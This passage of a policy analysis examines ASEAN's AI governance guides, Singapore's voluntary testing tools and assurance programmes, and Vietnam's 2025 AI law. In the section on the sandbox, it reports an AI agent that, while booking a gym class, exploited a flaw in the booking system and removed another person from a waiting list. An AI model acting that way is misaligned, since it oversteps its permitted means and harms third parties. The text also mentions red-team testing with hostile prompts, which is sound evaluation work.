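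On accountability, ASEAN recommends that developers, cloud companies, regulators and civil society work out together who is responsible for what, which could lead to a voluntary framework. This approach is based on cloud computing, where contracts commonly divide security duties between the provider and the customer. In the hospital's case, the developer might be responsible for the model's basic safeguards and the hospital for checking the Lao version with doctors.

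On data, the guide recommends that governments help collect open datasets in regional languages and align their approaches to personal data more closely. It describes three language models that could benefit. Thailand's government is investing about $3 million in ThaiLLM. The Vietnamese company VinAI trained PhoGPT on 102 billion words of Vietnamese, and Singapore's SEA-LION supports eleven languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. None of the recommended actions deals directly with copyright, even though it is one of the six risks.

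For development and deployment, ASEAN proposes regional safety guidelines and a common list of facts that developers should disclose to the organisations that use their models. It compares these disclosures to food labels. A label would help the hospital if it included test results in Lao, but the guide doesn't specify what must be on it and lets developers protect trade secrets.

### Incident reporting

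ASEAN describes an incident as a failure that causes sufficiently severe harm. Reporting usually begins inside an organisation, where staff need to know whom to tell and how to respond. The organisation may then have to inform customers, other companies in the supply chain or a regulator. ASEAN suggests matching the amount of reporting to the severity of the incident, and first checking whether existing rules on data breaches or cyberattacks require a report.

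Its one recommended action is to create a "common understanding" of how organisations define, track, document and report incidents. Governments would borrow terms from cybersecurity and the OECD's work on AI incidents. This is a sensible place to start, because two countries cannot compare their figures if one counts every wrong answer and the other only injuries.

A shared vocabulary does not ensure that organisations report problems, and ASEAN's description of an incident may leave out near misses. If the hospital's chatbot tells a patient with stroke symptoms to rest, but a relative calls an ambulance and nobody is harmed, the case may not count as an incident, even though other hospitals need to know about it. ASEAN does encourage organisations to report vulnerabilities before they cause harm, which might cover this case, but the recommendation sets no time limit for reports and names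 no office to receive them.

### Testing and assurance

Organisations that test their own systems have an interest in good results, so ASEAN recommends adding tests by independent third parties and, eventually, formal audits. It acknowledges that reliable testing methods are still being developed and that the region needs enough independent testers to use them.

The proposed remedy is a set of regional benchmarks, standard collections of questions or tasks that testers can score. Governments would also agree on a list of preferred testing tools and help organisations use them. The region needs its own benchmarks because the two collections ASEAN cites as examples are in English, so testers cannot use them to measure how a chatbot performs in languages such as Lao. One measures fairness with 23,679 prompts about subjects such as gender, race and religion, and the other measures toxic language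 with more than 100,000 prompts.

Project Moonshot, a free toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, is the guide's example of combining benchmarks with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The toolkit can generate hostile prompts automatically and turn test scores into a report for managers without technical training.

With a regional benchmark, the hospital could compare two chatbots on the same Lao questions. Someone would have to write those questions with Lao-speaking doctors and replace them as systems improve, but ASEAN doesn't assign anyone to do this. ASEAN also wants the benchmarks to be open, which helps small companies but lets developers train their models on the answers. That raises scores without making the systems safer. Keeping some questions secret would reduce this problem.

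A list of preferred tools might not save companies much work either. ASEAN hopes to reduce the burden of testing across borders but does not recommend that regulators accept one another's results. A company that tested its product in Singapore could still have to repeat the tests in Vietnam.

### Security and content provenance

The security recommendations cover rewards for people who find and report weaknesses, regular sharing of information about attacks, and guidelines on building secure systems from the start. National cybersecurity authorities would do much of this work, and they are better placed than most to begin because they already share information about cyber threats through a regional emergency response team. All member states have joined the team's information-sharing platform, according to the joint statement from the digital ministers' January 2026 meeting (ASEAN, 2026).

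Content provenance means establishing where a picture, recording or text came from. ASEAN discusses two techniques. In digital watermarking, the generator adds a pattern that people normally cannot notice but software can detect. In cryptographic provenance, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of the file's origin. The signature depends on the file's exact contents, so if someone alters the file, the record no longer matches it.

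Editing can damage a watermark, and a screenshot doesn't preserve a file's signed record. A missing mark also proves little about whether content is genuine, because old photographs and deepfakes from tools that don't add marks both lack one. ASEAN accepts that these methods have limits and probably need rules and enforcement to support them, but it recommends only sharing good practice and building a repository of real examples. It leaves each government to decide whether to require labels or punish people who remove them.

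ASEAN also advises members to adopt widely recognised technical standards instead of inventing their own. This is probably right, because much of the region's AI-generated content appears on global platforms such as YouTube and Instagram, which would have little reason to support a mark used only in Southeast Asia.

### Safety research and AI for public good

ASEAN proposes regional forums where safety and alignment researchers share their work and agree on priorities. It also recommends that any AI safety institutes set up by member states coordinate to avoid duplicating work, and that ASEAN use them to join international discussions. The guide does not recommend that any government establish an institute or fund research. Forums are useful to countries that already have researchers, but participants from Laos or Timor-Leste would mostly be listening. ASEAN AI Safe, which leaders agreed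 to establish nine months later, is partly a response to this gap.

In the last area, AI for public good, the guide recommends that members compile examples of responsible use, especially in public services, and educate citizens and workers, including on how to recognise AI-generated content.

The use cases at the end of the guide are again favourable. Two of the four, ThaiLLM and PhoGPT, are mainly about building models for local languages and give no results from tests for harmful output. A third describes the internal responsible AI programme at Accenture, a consultancy. Accenture's specialists also advised on the guide, and the firm is the source of the guide's estimate that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the Asia-Pacific region through 2038.

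### Changes from Singapore's framework

The nine areas have the same names and order as those in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published in May 2024. ASEAN lists that framework among its references, along with documents from the EU, China, the United States and several companies.

The regional version gives more weight to local languages and to keeping members' rules compatible. It also turns Singapore's proposals into work for ASEAN, which weakens several of them. For example, Singapore called for incident management systems, while ASEAN calls for a common understanding of incident reporting. Singapore's framework also discussed insurance and indemnities for users who suffer harm, and the use of copyrighted works in training. The regional version recommends no action on either. Members' national laws differ on these matters,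 so leaving them out probably made consensus easier.

### The Responsible AI Roadmap

The *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (2025-2030)* (the Roadmap) contains the advice to national governments that the Expanded Guide lacks. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for it, the contractor DAI produced it, and the consultancy Access Partnership developed its lists of actions. The Roadmap refers to ASEAN's guidance on generative AI as "upcoming", so its drafters could not build on the finished version.

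According to the Roadmap, earlier AI initiatives in the region faltered because agencies had overlapping plans or unclear mandates, governments favoured projects that attracted investors, and countries were at very different stages of digital development. The Roadmap concludes that uniform top-down instructions rarely work in ASEAN.

The Responsible AI Roadmap lists 15 actions for ASEAN and its committees, covering skills, inclusion, governance and cooperation. It lists another 23 for national governments, grouped into three tiers of readiness. An annex gives the criteria and scoring for assigning a country to a tier.

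| Tier | Examples of actions for governments |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Write a national AI strategy. Choose a body to coordinate it. Teach basic digital skills. Enforce privacy rules better. Build ways to reduce and monitor risks. |
| Promising | Give the national AI body the power to coordinate ministries. Promote tools for reducing risk. Set up a sandbox for supervised trials. Help businesses adopt AI. |
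| Advanced | Update AI governance frameworks as new problems appear. Write rules to protect at-risk groups. Help agencies share data. Develop privacy-enhancing technologies, which allow analysis of data without exposing personal details. |

The tiers address a common objection to regional AI policy, that the same advice cannot suit both Singapore and Laos. A ministry with no AI staff can start by choosing a coordinating body. It is puzzling, though, that the emerging tier is assigned to develop and maintain a regional repository of AI use cases, since its governments have the least capacity to do so.

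The Roadmap runs to 2030 and sets objectives and milestones that officials are meant to be able to track. ASEAN could measure progress by repeating the readiness assessment. The scores would show whether governments were better prepared, but not whether the AI systems in their hospitals and banks had become safer.

Safety testing is a small part of the Roadmap. One of the 38 action headings concerns incentives for inclusive design and testing, and none mentions incident reporting or AI safety institutes. The Roadmap's eight priority actions are all regional and include support for start-ups, better infrastructure and more dialogue.

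### Whether ASEAN approved the Roadmap

Observers disagreed in 2025 about whether ASEAN had endorsed the Roadmap. The clearest official statement comes from Secretary-General Kao (2025), who said in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* that digital ministers had approved both the Expanded Guide and the Roadmap in January 2025.

The ministers' documents do not confirm that date. In the joint statement of the Bangkok meeting, ASEAN (2025) welcomed the Expanded Guide but did not mention the Roadmap, and the Bangkok declaration also omits it. Digital Policy Alert, an independent policy tracker, gives the date as 5 March 2025 in its entry *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted*. That might be when ASEAN published a text that ministers had already approved.

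The Roadmap is not binding, but later documents treat it as current policy. The Secretariat's Digital Outlook, which ASEAN (2026) published in July, lists it with the two guides among the region's AI initiatives. The evidence therefore favours Kao's account that ASEAN approved the Roadmap in 2025, though the month is uncertain.

### Actors, deadlines and AI agents

None of the Expanded Guide's fourteen actions has a deadline. Most name only "ASEAN" as the actor, so it is unclear whether ministers, WG-AI or the Secretariat should act first. The main exception is data protection, where ASEAN suggests using an existing annual forum of privacy authorities. The Bangkok declaration gives WG-AI a general role, but it doesn't divide up the work or set dates either.

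A firmer version of the incident recommendation might require WG-AI to publish a one-page reporting form by a set date and ask each member to name an office to receive completed forms. Officials could then see which members had named one. The Roadmap comes closer to this because it assigns actions to governments by tier and sets a 2030 target. An emerging government can check whether it has named a coordinating body, though it would have more trouble checking whether it had "built" risk monitoring.

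There is a case for leaving out dates for technical details, because testing methods were immature in early 2025 and a fixed standard could have become obsolete within months. That reason does not apply to simple tasks such as choosing a contact office.

A larger gap concerns AI agents. A person may still reject a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent can send a payment or delete a patient's record before anyone notices. Question-and-answer benchmarks test agents poorly, so testers need to record what an agent does in a simulated hospital or bank. Deployers also need to limit which files and accounts it can use. The Expanded Guide mentions agents only as a future risk. The ASEAN ministers' statement of January 2026 cited the two guides by their original dates and announced no revision for agents or newer models.

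### AI in the Digital Masterplan 2030

At that meeting in Hanoi, the ministers also adopted the Digital Masterplan 2030. AI is much more prominent in it than in the 2021 masterplan, where AI shared one action with radio spectrum. According to *ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030* (2026), a summary by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, most of the AI governance measures come under the seventh of eight desired outcomes, which also covers green technology.

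The masterplan commits ASEAN to implementing both guides and the Roadmap and to strengthening its collective AI capacity through WG-AI and ASEAN AI Safe. It also calls for new regional guidance on risk oversight and safety, and for ASEAN standards that match international ones. The guidance would be a good place to address AI agents.

JETRO describes a first phase from 2026 to 2028 for building skills and running pilot projects, and a second in 2029 and 2030 for expanding them. Each action has a high, medium or low priority, and high-priority actions should start early. The chapter on implementation includes a section on measuring success. But the foreword to ASEAN's *Digital Masterplan 2030* (2026) states that the masterplan does not seek to impose obligations on member states. In *ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting 2026*, the consultants Mah and Amjad (2026) likewise regard it as a signal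 of direction whose effect will depend on national priorities and capacity.

In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the ministers called AI a new form of essential infrastructure. They agreed to bring their AI policies closer together and strengthen "collective safety efforts" under WG-AI's leadership. The practical steps they listed were sharing advice on AI infrastructure, exploring uses for AI and setting up sandboxes. Sandboxes could include safety tests, but the declaration does not require them to. The ministers are next scheduled to meet in Bandar Seri Begawan, Brunei, in January 2027, when they could approve more specific guidance.

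## Singapore's voluntary frameworks and public testing tools

Much of ASEAN's guidance on AI began as Singapore's advice to its own companies. Singapore has since extended that advice to AI agents, which the regional guides barely cover. It also has more capacity for testing AI systems than any other ASEAN member. The government provides free testing software, an accreditation scheme for testing firms and an AI safety institute. Nearly all of this is voluntary for companies, although some harmful uses of AI are illegal.

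### The Model Framework from 2019 to 2026

The first edition of the Model AI Governance Framework, published in January 2019, introduced the four components that ASEAN later adopted. The second edition, published a year later, added advice on robustness and on reproducibility, the ability of someone else to repeat a process and get the same result. It also came with a self-assessment guide, which ASEAN adapted for Annex A.

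The 2024 framework for generative AI, the model for ASEAN's Expanded Guide, added advice on shared responsibility, independent testing, incident reporting and content provenance.

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced its newest framework in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It is for organisations that deploy AI agents. Suppose the hospital in Vientiane lets an agent manage its appointments. If it followed the framework, the hospital would give the agent access to the calendar but not to medical records, and require a nurse to approve any cancellation. It would also test the agent before launch, restrict it to approved services and explain to patients and staff what it can do.

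IMDA updated the framework in May 2026 with examples from companies such as PwC and Tencent. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### Checking a model with AI Verify

AI Verify consists of a checklist and a software toolkit. IMDA and the data protection commission released a trial version in May 2022 and made the code public in June 2023. The toolkit tests traditional models, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will default. AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* describes roughly the following process:

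1. The company decides what its report will contain, either with a template or page by page. This determines which tests and checks it must complete.
2. It uploads the model and a set of test data. The software runs black-box tests, which compare inputs with outputs and do not examine the model's internal workings. They cover fairness, explainability and robustness.
3. Staff go through the checklist and mark each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A "yes" means that the company has documents to support it, such as a written policy on what to tell customers.
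4. The toolkit combines the results in a report, with explanations and suggested improvements.

The checklist covers eleven principles. It grew from 85 items in 2023 to 106 in the current version, which also applies to generative AI. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* dates this version to May 2025. Safety items rose from 9 to 17, while fairness items fell from 10 to 6.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), a mock-up for an invented lender, shows roughly what a customer or auditor would see. The lender answered "yes" to 32 items, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The summary page lists all three technical tests as having run successfully, which means only that the software finished. In the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the software altered the data slightly. The report includes a warning about this drop, without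 explaining that a coin toss would also achieve 50% on a question with two possible answers.

The fairness test compares error rates for two genders. In the mock-up, the gap on one measure was four percentage points for one predicted outcome and one point for the other, and the lender decides whether that is acceptable. The lender also selects the measure, with some guidance from the toolkit, so it could choose one that makes its model look fairer. A chart lists gender and race among the eight factors that influence the model's predictions. The advice beside it covers how much of this information to share with stakeholders, but not whether a lender should use race at all.

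AI Verify does not issue certifications. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the framework sets no ethical standards and has no pass or fail. A report is still useful to a buyer who knows how to read it, because it presents a model's weaknesses in a standard format. Singapore has also mapped the checklist to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and to an American risk framework, so a company can use much of the same paperwork in several countries.

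### Testing chatbots with Project Moonshot

Project Moonshot tests applications built on large language models, while the AI Verify toolkit tests traditional AI applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *News*, companies can use Moonshot both before and after they release an application.

A tester connects Moonshot to the application and chooses sets of questions or adds new ones. The software sends the questions and scores the answers, either by comparing them with correct ones or by having another language model judge them. The tester can then try red teaming by typing hostile prompts or letting the software generate variations. Moonshot's report gives scores for each set of questions, which the company can compare with scores for an earlier version or a rival product.

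IMDA's starter kit for these tests covers four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. In the hospital's chatbot, a hallucination might be an invented drug dose. The scores apply only to the questions asked and the version of the chatbot tested. If the supplier later replaces the underlying model, the hospital has to test again.

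Testers who choose different questions and scoring rules will get different results for the same chatbot. Singapore is trying to reduce this problem through a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. Government agencies announced the proposal in Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

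### The assurance pilot and sandbox

In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from ten industries and were based in Singapore and eight other places. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or about to be, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not only the model inside it.

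Ready-made benchmarks were of little use except for checking whether public-facing applications produced harmful content. Testers mostly needed questions about the particular task. They used both people and other language models to judge the answers, and AI Verify Foundation concluded that people could not keep up with the volume alone but had to check the models' judgments. The regional benchmarks that ASEAN has proposed may also be of limited use, because the hospital in Vientiane would still need questions about its own procedures.

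The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Tests last up to three months, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, which appears to include the original 17. The applications include a Changi General Hospital chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance. The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a Thai bank, tested a chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Latin letters. Few English-language benchmarks would show how well a system handles the last two.

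Participants publish their methods and the difficulties they met, but AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* promises to keep the test results confidential. Firms can also exclude regulators from the exercise. These terms probably attract companies that would otherwise stay away, but the confidentiality means outsiders can't find out how many of the 30 applications did badly. Companies that volunteer for testing are also likely to be more careful than average.

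Pilot participants asked for an accreditation scheme so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system. The AI Verify Foundation accredited the first five firms in October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts twelve months and applies to the tester. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cautions that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of any system the firm tests.

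On the same day, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that the kit checks both an agent's result and how the agent reached it. Chee also describes a case in which someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent exploited a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent completed its task could have missed the problem.

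### The AI Safety Institute

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is a partnership between IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. IMDA handles policy and relations with other governments, and the centre leads the technical work. According to the institute's *About Us* page, it mainly tests how systems perform in different languages and cultures and how agents behave. The institute also studies emotional dependence on AI and runs tests with institutes abroad.

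The safety institute's resources are hard to judge. IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave the Digital Trust Centre S$50 million over five years from October 2022, and the centre aimed to train 100 researchers and engineers. But the grant predates the centre's work as a safety institute and, according to the centre's *About Us* page, also pays for research grants, engineering support for companies and work on other "trust technologies". Neither organisation's description of the institute gives a separate budget or staff count. The grant period ends in late 2027, while Singapore is chairing ASEAN.

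The institute's remit covers testing, research and partnerships. The institute has no power to demand access to a model, order a company to fix one or delay its release. It depends on developers' cooperation for any access beyond what the public has.

### Where Singapore has binding rules

Singapore has no general AI law, but several of its laws apply to AI. In an answer to parliament, MDDI (2025) named the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act. For example, a lender that misuses customers' data cannot defend itself by saying that AI governance is voluntary.

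Other laws deal with particular harms. In October 2024, Parliament passed an election law that bans realistic, digitally manipulated material showing candidates saying or doing things they did not. The ban runs from the formal start of an election until polls close, and covers material made with ordinary editing software as well as AI. A social media company that disobeys an order to remove such material faces a fine of up to S$1 million. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act provides for a commission that victims of online abuse can turn to. The government planned to set it up by June 2026, according to Conventus Law.

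These laws mostly punish harmful conduct or help victims afterwards. They don't require companies to test a chatbot or agent before releasing it.

### Is voluntary testing enough?

Singapore has about six million people, depends on trade and imports most of its advanced AI. If it imposed a demanding test of its own, foreign developers might delay releasing products there. A voluntary test that matches international standards is less of a burden to them and gives local companies results to show customers abroad. Testing methods are also immature. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, an MP asked whether Singapore would make content filters and watermarks compulsory for high-risk AI tools. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing.

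The objection is that the system depends on firms' goodwill. Opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn the framework for AI agents into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors, and MDDI (2026) answered in May. As with the 2024 Guide, voluntary safeguards are weakest where the people at risk, such as rejected job applicants, cannot see the test results or go elsewhere.

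Immature testing methods are a good reason not to write a pass mark into law, but a less convincing reason to avoid all obligations. The government could require companies to have high-risk systems tested and to keep the results for regulators, while letting accredited testers choose the method. Because only five firms are accredited, it would have to start with a few uses, such as hiring and medical advice.

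In September 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, raised the possibility of AI safety regulation and used aviation as a model, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). The following month, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering tighter safeguards as systems became more autonomous. Ministers have a great deal of discretion over whether to regulate, because MDDI bases the decision on how companies deploy the technology, what harm it could do and whether existing measures work.

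### The UN proposal and plans for 2027

Singapore is more open to binding rules at the international level. On 26 September 2026, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the United Nations (UN) General Assembly that governments should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He warned of loss of control over autonomous systems, their use to create weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. He also suggested an international body to set technical standards, citing the UN agencies for telecommunications and nuclear energy as examples, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026).

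A framework convention usually establishes principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 but did not agree on binding emission targets until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. A similar delay would be a serious weakness in a convention on AI. Balakrishnan's suggestion is still consistent with Singapore's voluntary approach at home. Singapore cannot supervise the foreign laboratories that build the most capable models, but a treaty could oblige their governments to do so.

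Singapore's plans as ASEAN chair are more commercial. In June 2026, Teo promised to help small businesses, workers and governments use AI, and to invest in shared language models and governance toolkits. Baharudin (2026) reports in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* that Teo also wants to ease data flows between members and align their approaches to AI governance. According to Tham (2026), in *Singapore to prioritise deeper integration and wider partnerships as ASEAN chair*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called AI an opportunity for the region at the handover in November and chose the theme "Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships".

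The toolkits would be the most direct way to spread Singapore's testing methods, since other governments could translate them and add local questions. Singapore already chairs WG-AI, so in 2027 it will lead both the summits and the working group that drafts AI policy. It can put agent testing on both agendas, but the other ten members must still agree to any regional programme.

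## Vietnam's binding law on AI

Vietnam has gone further than Singapore by making many of its AI rules compulsory. Its National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025. When the law took effect on 1 March 2026, Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law in force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The law applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations that develop, supply or use AI in the country. It does not cover AI activities solely for defence, security or cryptography.

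Two later documents supply much of the detail. The government issued Decree 142 on 30 April 2026, and it took effect the next day. Decision 33, the prime minister's list of high-risk systems, took effect on 15 August.

### From an industry law to an AI law

Vietnam first legislated on AI in the Law on Digital Technology Industry of mid-2025, which aimed to build up the country's technology sector and also covered semiconductors and digital assets. Its measures include preferences in public procurement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Le and Do write in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law* that it offered only a framework of principles on AI. *Vietnam’s AI Push* (2025), by Tilleke & Gibbins, reported that the Ministry of Science and Technology announced in September 2025 that a separate AI law would follow by the end of the year. The new law repealed the industry law's chapter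 on AI, which had been in force for two months.

Officials and state media gave several reasons for the change. Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology* cites uncertainty about who was liable when AI caused harm, worries about dependence on foreign technology, and the lack of a stable legal basis for companies to invest. The law also had to write into law resolutions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam’s first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025). That helps explain the speed of the change, because a bill that carries out party policy meets little resistance in a one-party state. Viet Nam News' *Vietnam’s National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 429 of 434 deputies voted for the bill.

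The law is industrial policy as well as regulation. Ten of its 35 articles promote AI through measures such as public computing infrastructure, a development fund and vouchers for start-ups. Nguyen Manh Hung, then the science and technology minister, told deputies that the law's safeguards drew on the EU and South Korea, while its support for industry drew on Japan, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

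### Who has which duties

The law divides responsibility among four roles, and one organisation can hold several of them. The duties below follow the government's translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Role | Definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds, trains or fine-tunes a system | After a serious incident, fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. |
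| Provider (the supplier) | Puts a system on the market or into use under its own name | Classify the system's risk. Mark AI-generated sound, images and video. For high-risk systems, also manage risks, check data quality, keep technical files and logs, and make human control possible. |
| Deployer | Uses a system in its work or business | Label misleading content and report serious incidents. Use high-risk systems only as intended, monitor them and keep people able to step in. |
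| User | Interacts with a system or uses its output | Report serious incidents. With high-risk systems, follow the instructions and do not tamper with them. |

If the hospital with the medical chatbot were in Hanoi, it would be the deployer and its patients would be users. The company selling the chatbot would be the provider, even if another company had trained the underlying model.

### Three risk classes and a list of 46 systems

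Like the 2024 Guide, the law has three tiers of risk, but it defines them differently. High-risk systems can cause significant harm to life, health, legal rights or the national interest. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. All other systems are low-risk.

The definition of high risk is broad, but the prime minister's list of high-risk systems is narrow. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that only listed systems carry the heavier duties. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) counts 46 of them: 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in the courts. Both healthcare entries concern surgical robots. The list omits diagnostic tools, which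 could cause significant harm by missing tumours, and software that screens job applicants. The Hanoi chatbot would probably be medium-risk.

A list gives companies more certainty than the Guide's two axes, but a dangerous new use stays outside the high-risk class until the prime minister adds it.

### Classification and conformity assessment

Providers classify their own systems before putting them into use. For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider prepares a dossier on the system's purpose, affected users, main input data and safeguards, then notifies the science ministry through an online portal. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), the portal is designed to return an identification code automatically, so no official has to approve the classification first.

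Providers are legally responsible for the accuracy of their classifications, and officials can order a new classification or suspend the system. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* adds that the duty to classify falls on the company that turns a foundation model into a product and does not apply to the model itself. If a deployer then changes what the product does and creates new risks, the deployer and the company must review the classification together.

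High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, records and human control. The provider must complete it before launch and repeat it after significant changes. Decision 33 specifies which of its listed systems need a certificate from an independent body that the authorities have registered or recognised. For the others, the provider can assess its own system or hire such a body.

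Most of these requirements concern procedures, and the law sets no maximum error rate. Vietnam may also lack assessors. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (May 2026) warned that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out assessments.

### The loan model under the law

Suppose the bank from the earlier loan example is Vietnamese and built the model itself, so it is both provider and deployer. As before, the model is wrong more often for rural applicants, and loan officers make the final decisions.

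The model is high-risk under the 2024 Guide but probably low-risk under Vietnamese law. Decision 33 covers credit scoring and automated lending only "without independent approval by credit officers", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). The model is also unlikely to be medium-risk, because applicants do not interact with it. It would become high-risk under Vietnamese law if the bank let it decide alone.

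| | 2024 Guide | Law, if officers approve each loan | Law, if the model decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk class | High | Probably low | High |
| Check before launch | Advises testing | No conformity assessment | Requires a conformity assessment |
| Too little rural data | Advises the bank to correct it | General principle of fairness | Requires suitable and representative data, as far as necessary to limit risk |
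| Human control | Advises tight control | General principle of human oversight | Requires people to monitor the model and be able to step in |
| Records | Recommends keeping completed assessments | Bank must answer officials if there are signs of a violation or harm | Requires technical files, logs and notice to the ministry |
| Harm to an applicant | No legal remedy | Ordinary civil law | Bank must compensate for damage even if it followed the rules, with few exceptions |

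The requirement for representative data comes from Article 15 of Decree 142, which Nam Dương sets out in full in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* This requirement would oblige the bank to look into its shortage of rural data, but not to reduce the gap in error rates to any particular figure.

Whether the model counts as high-risk depends largely on what "independent approval" means. An officer with only a couple of minutes per application may agree with the model almost every time. Tilleke & Gibbins interpret many of the listed categories as covering decisions without meaningful human review. On that reading, a cursory approval should not keep the model out of the high-risk class. But a bank can show that an officer signed the file more easily than an inspector can prove that nobody read it. The law therefore gives the bank a reason to keep its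 loan officers, but not necessarily to give them enough time to review applications. Inspectors could ask how often officers overrule the model.

Banking rules may fill some of this gap. A draft circular from the central bank would let customers contest decisions based on AI and require bank staff to review them, according to VietnamPlus' *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking*. The Guide merely calls such a review reasonable. In April 2026, Baker McKenzie expected the central bank to issue the circular that year (*Vietnam draft circular on AI deployment in banking*, 2026).

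### Labels on AI content

If a system interacts with people, its provider must design it so that users know they are dealing with AI. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or signed metadata, on the audio, images and video their systems generate. Deployers must tell the public when AI-generated content, including text, could mislead them about whether events or people are real. Deepfakes of real people and recreations of real events need an easily recognisable label. Films and artworks can carry the label in a way that does not spoil them.

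Decree 142 exempts technical edits that leave the meaning unchanged, text correction and translation, material that stays inside an organisation, and controlled research. VCI Legal reports that the marking and labelling duties applied from 1 May 2026 with no grace period.

Unlike ASEAN's advice on content provenance, Vietnam's rule gives officials grounds to act against a company that leaves its videos unmarked. But it does not make watermarks harder to damage, and a fraudster using foreign software has no reason to add one.

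### Incident reports

Unlike the Expanded Guide, Decree 142 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. An emergency or loss of control requires a preliminary report within 72 hours, and other serious incidents require one within five working days. A report on the remedy is due within 15 days of the preliminary report. The provider normally files the reports, but the deployer does so if nobody can reach the provider. Filing a report is not an admission of fault, which should make companies less reluctant to report incidents. The government relaxed the deadlines from earlier drafts, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

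It is less clear whether near misses count. In VGP's translation, a serious incident includes an event that "poses a risk" of significant harm. Another English version, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses "is likely to cause". Either wording could cover the chatbot that tells a stroke patient to rest, even if a relative calls an ambulance in time. But Viet An Law's summary of the decree lists only events that have already caused serious consequences, so a hospital that relied on the summary might not report the case. The law has no specific arrangement for passing reports to other ASEAN governments.

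### Prohibited acts

ASEAN's guides ban no uses of AI, whereas Article 7 of the Vietnamese law lists prohibited acts. Nobody may use AI to break other laws, to exploit children, elderly people or other vulnerable groups in ways that harm them, or to systematically deceive people with simulations of real people or events that cause serious harm. The law also prohibits training AI on unlawfully obtained data, disabling human control and removing mandatory labels.

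Another ban covers fake content that could seriously threaten national security or public order. It could help against a forged evacuation order, but its wording is broad enough that officials could also apply it to political satire. The list of bans does not name social scoring. Some government uses of AI to sort people by ethnicity or religion are on the high-risk list, so the law allows them if they meet the requirements.

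### The regulator, penalties and foreign suppliers

The Ministry of Science and Technology is the lead regulator, while other ministries and provincial governments supervise AI in their own fields and areas. The science ministry also promotes the AI industry. It is due to set up the AI development fund and clusters of AI companies in 2026 and 2027, according to VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*. It may therefore hesitate to suspend a product from a company it has supported.

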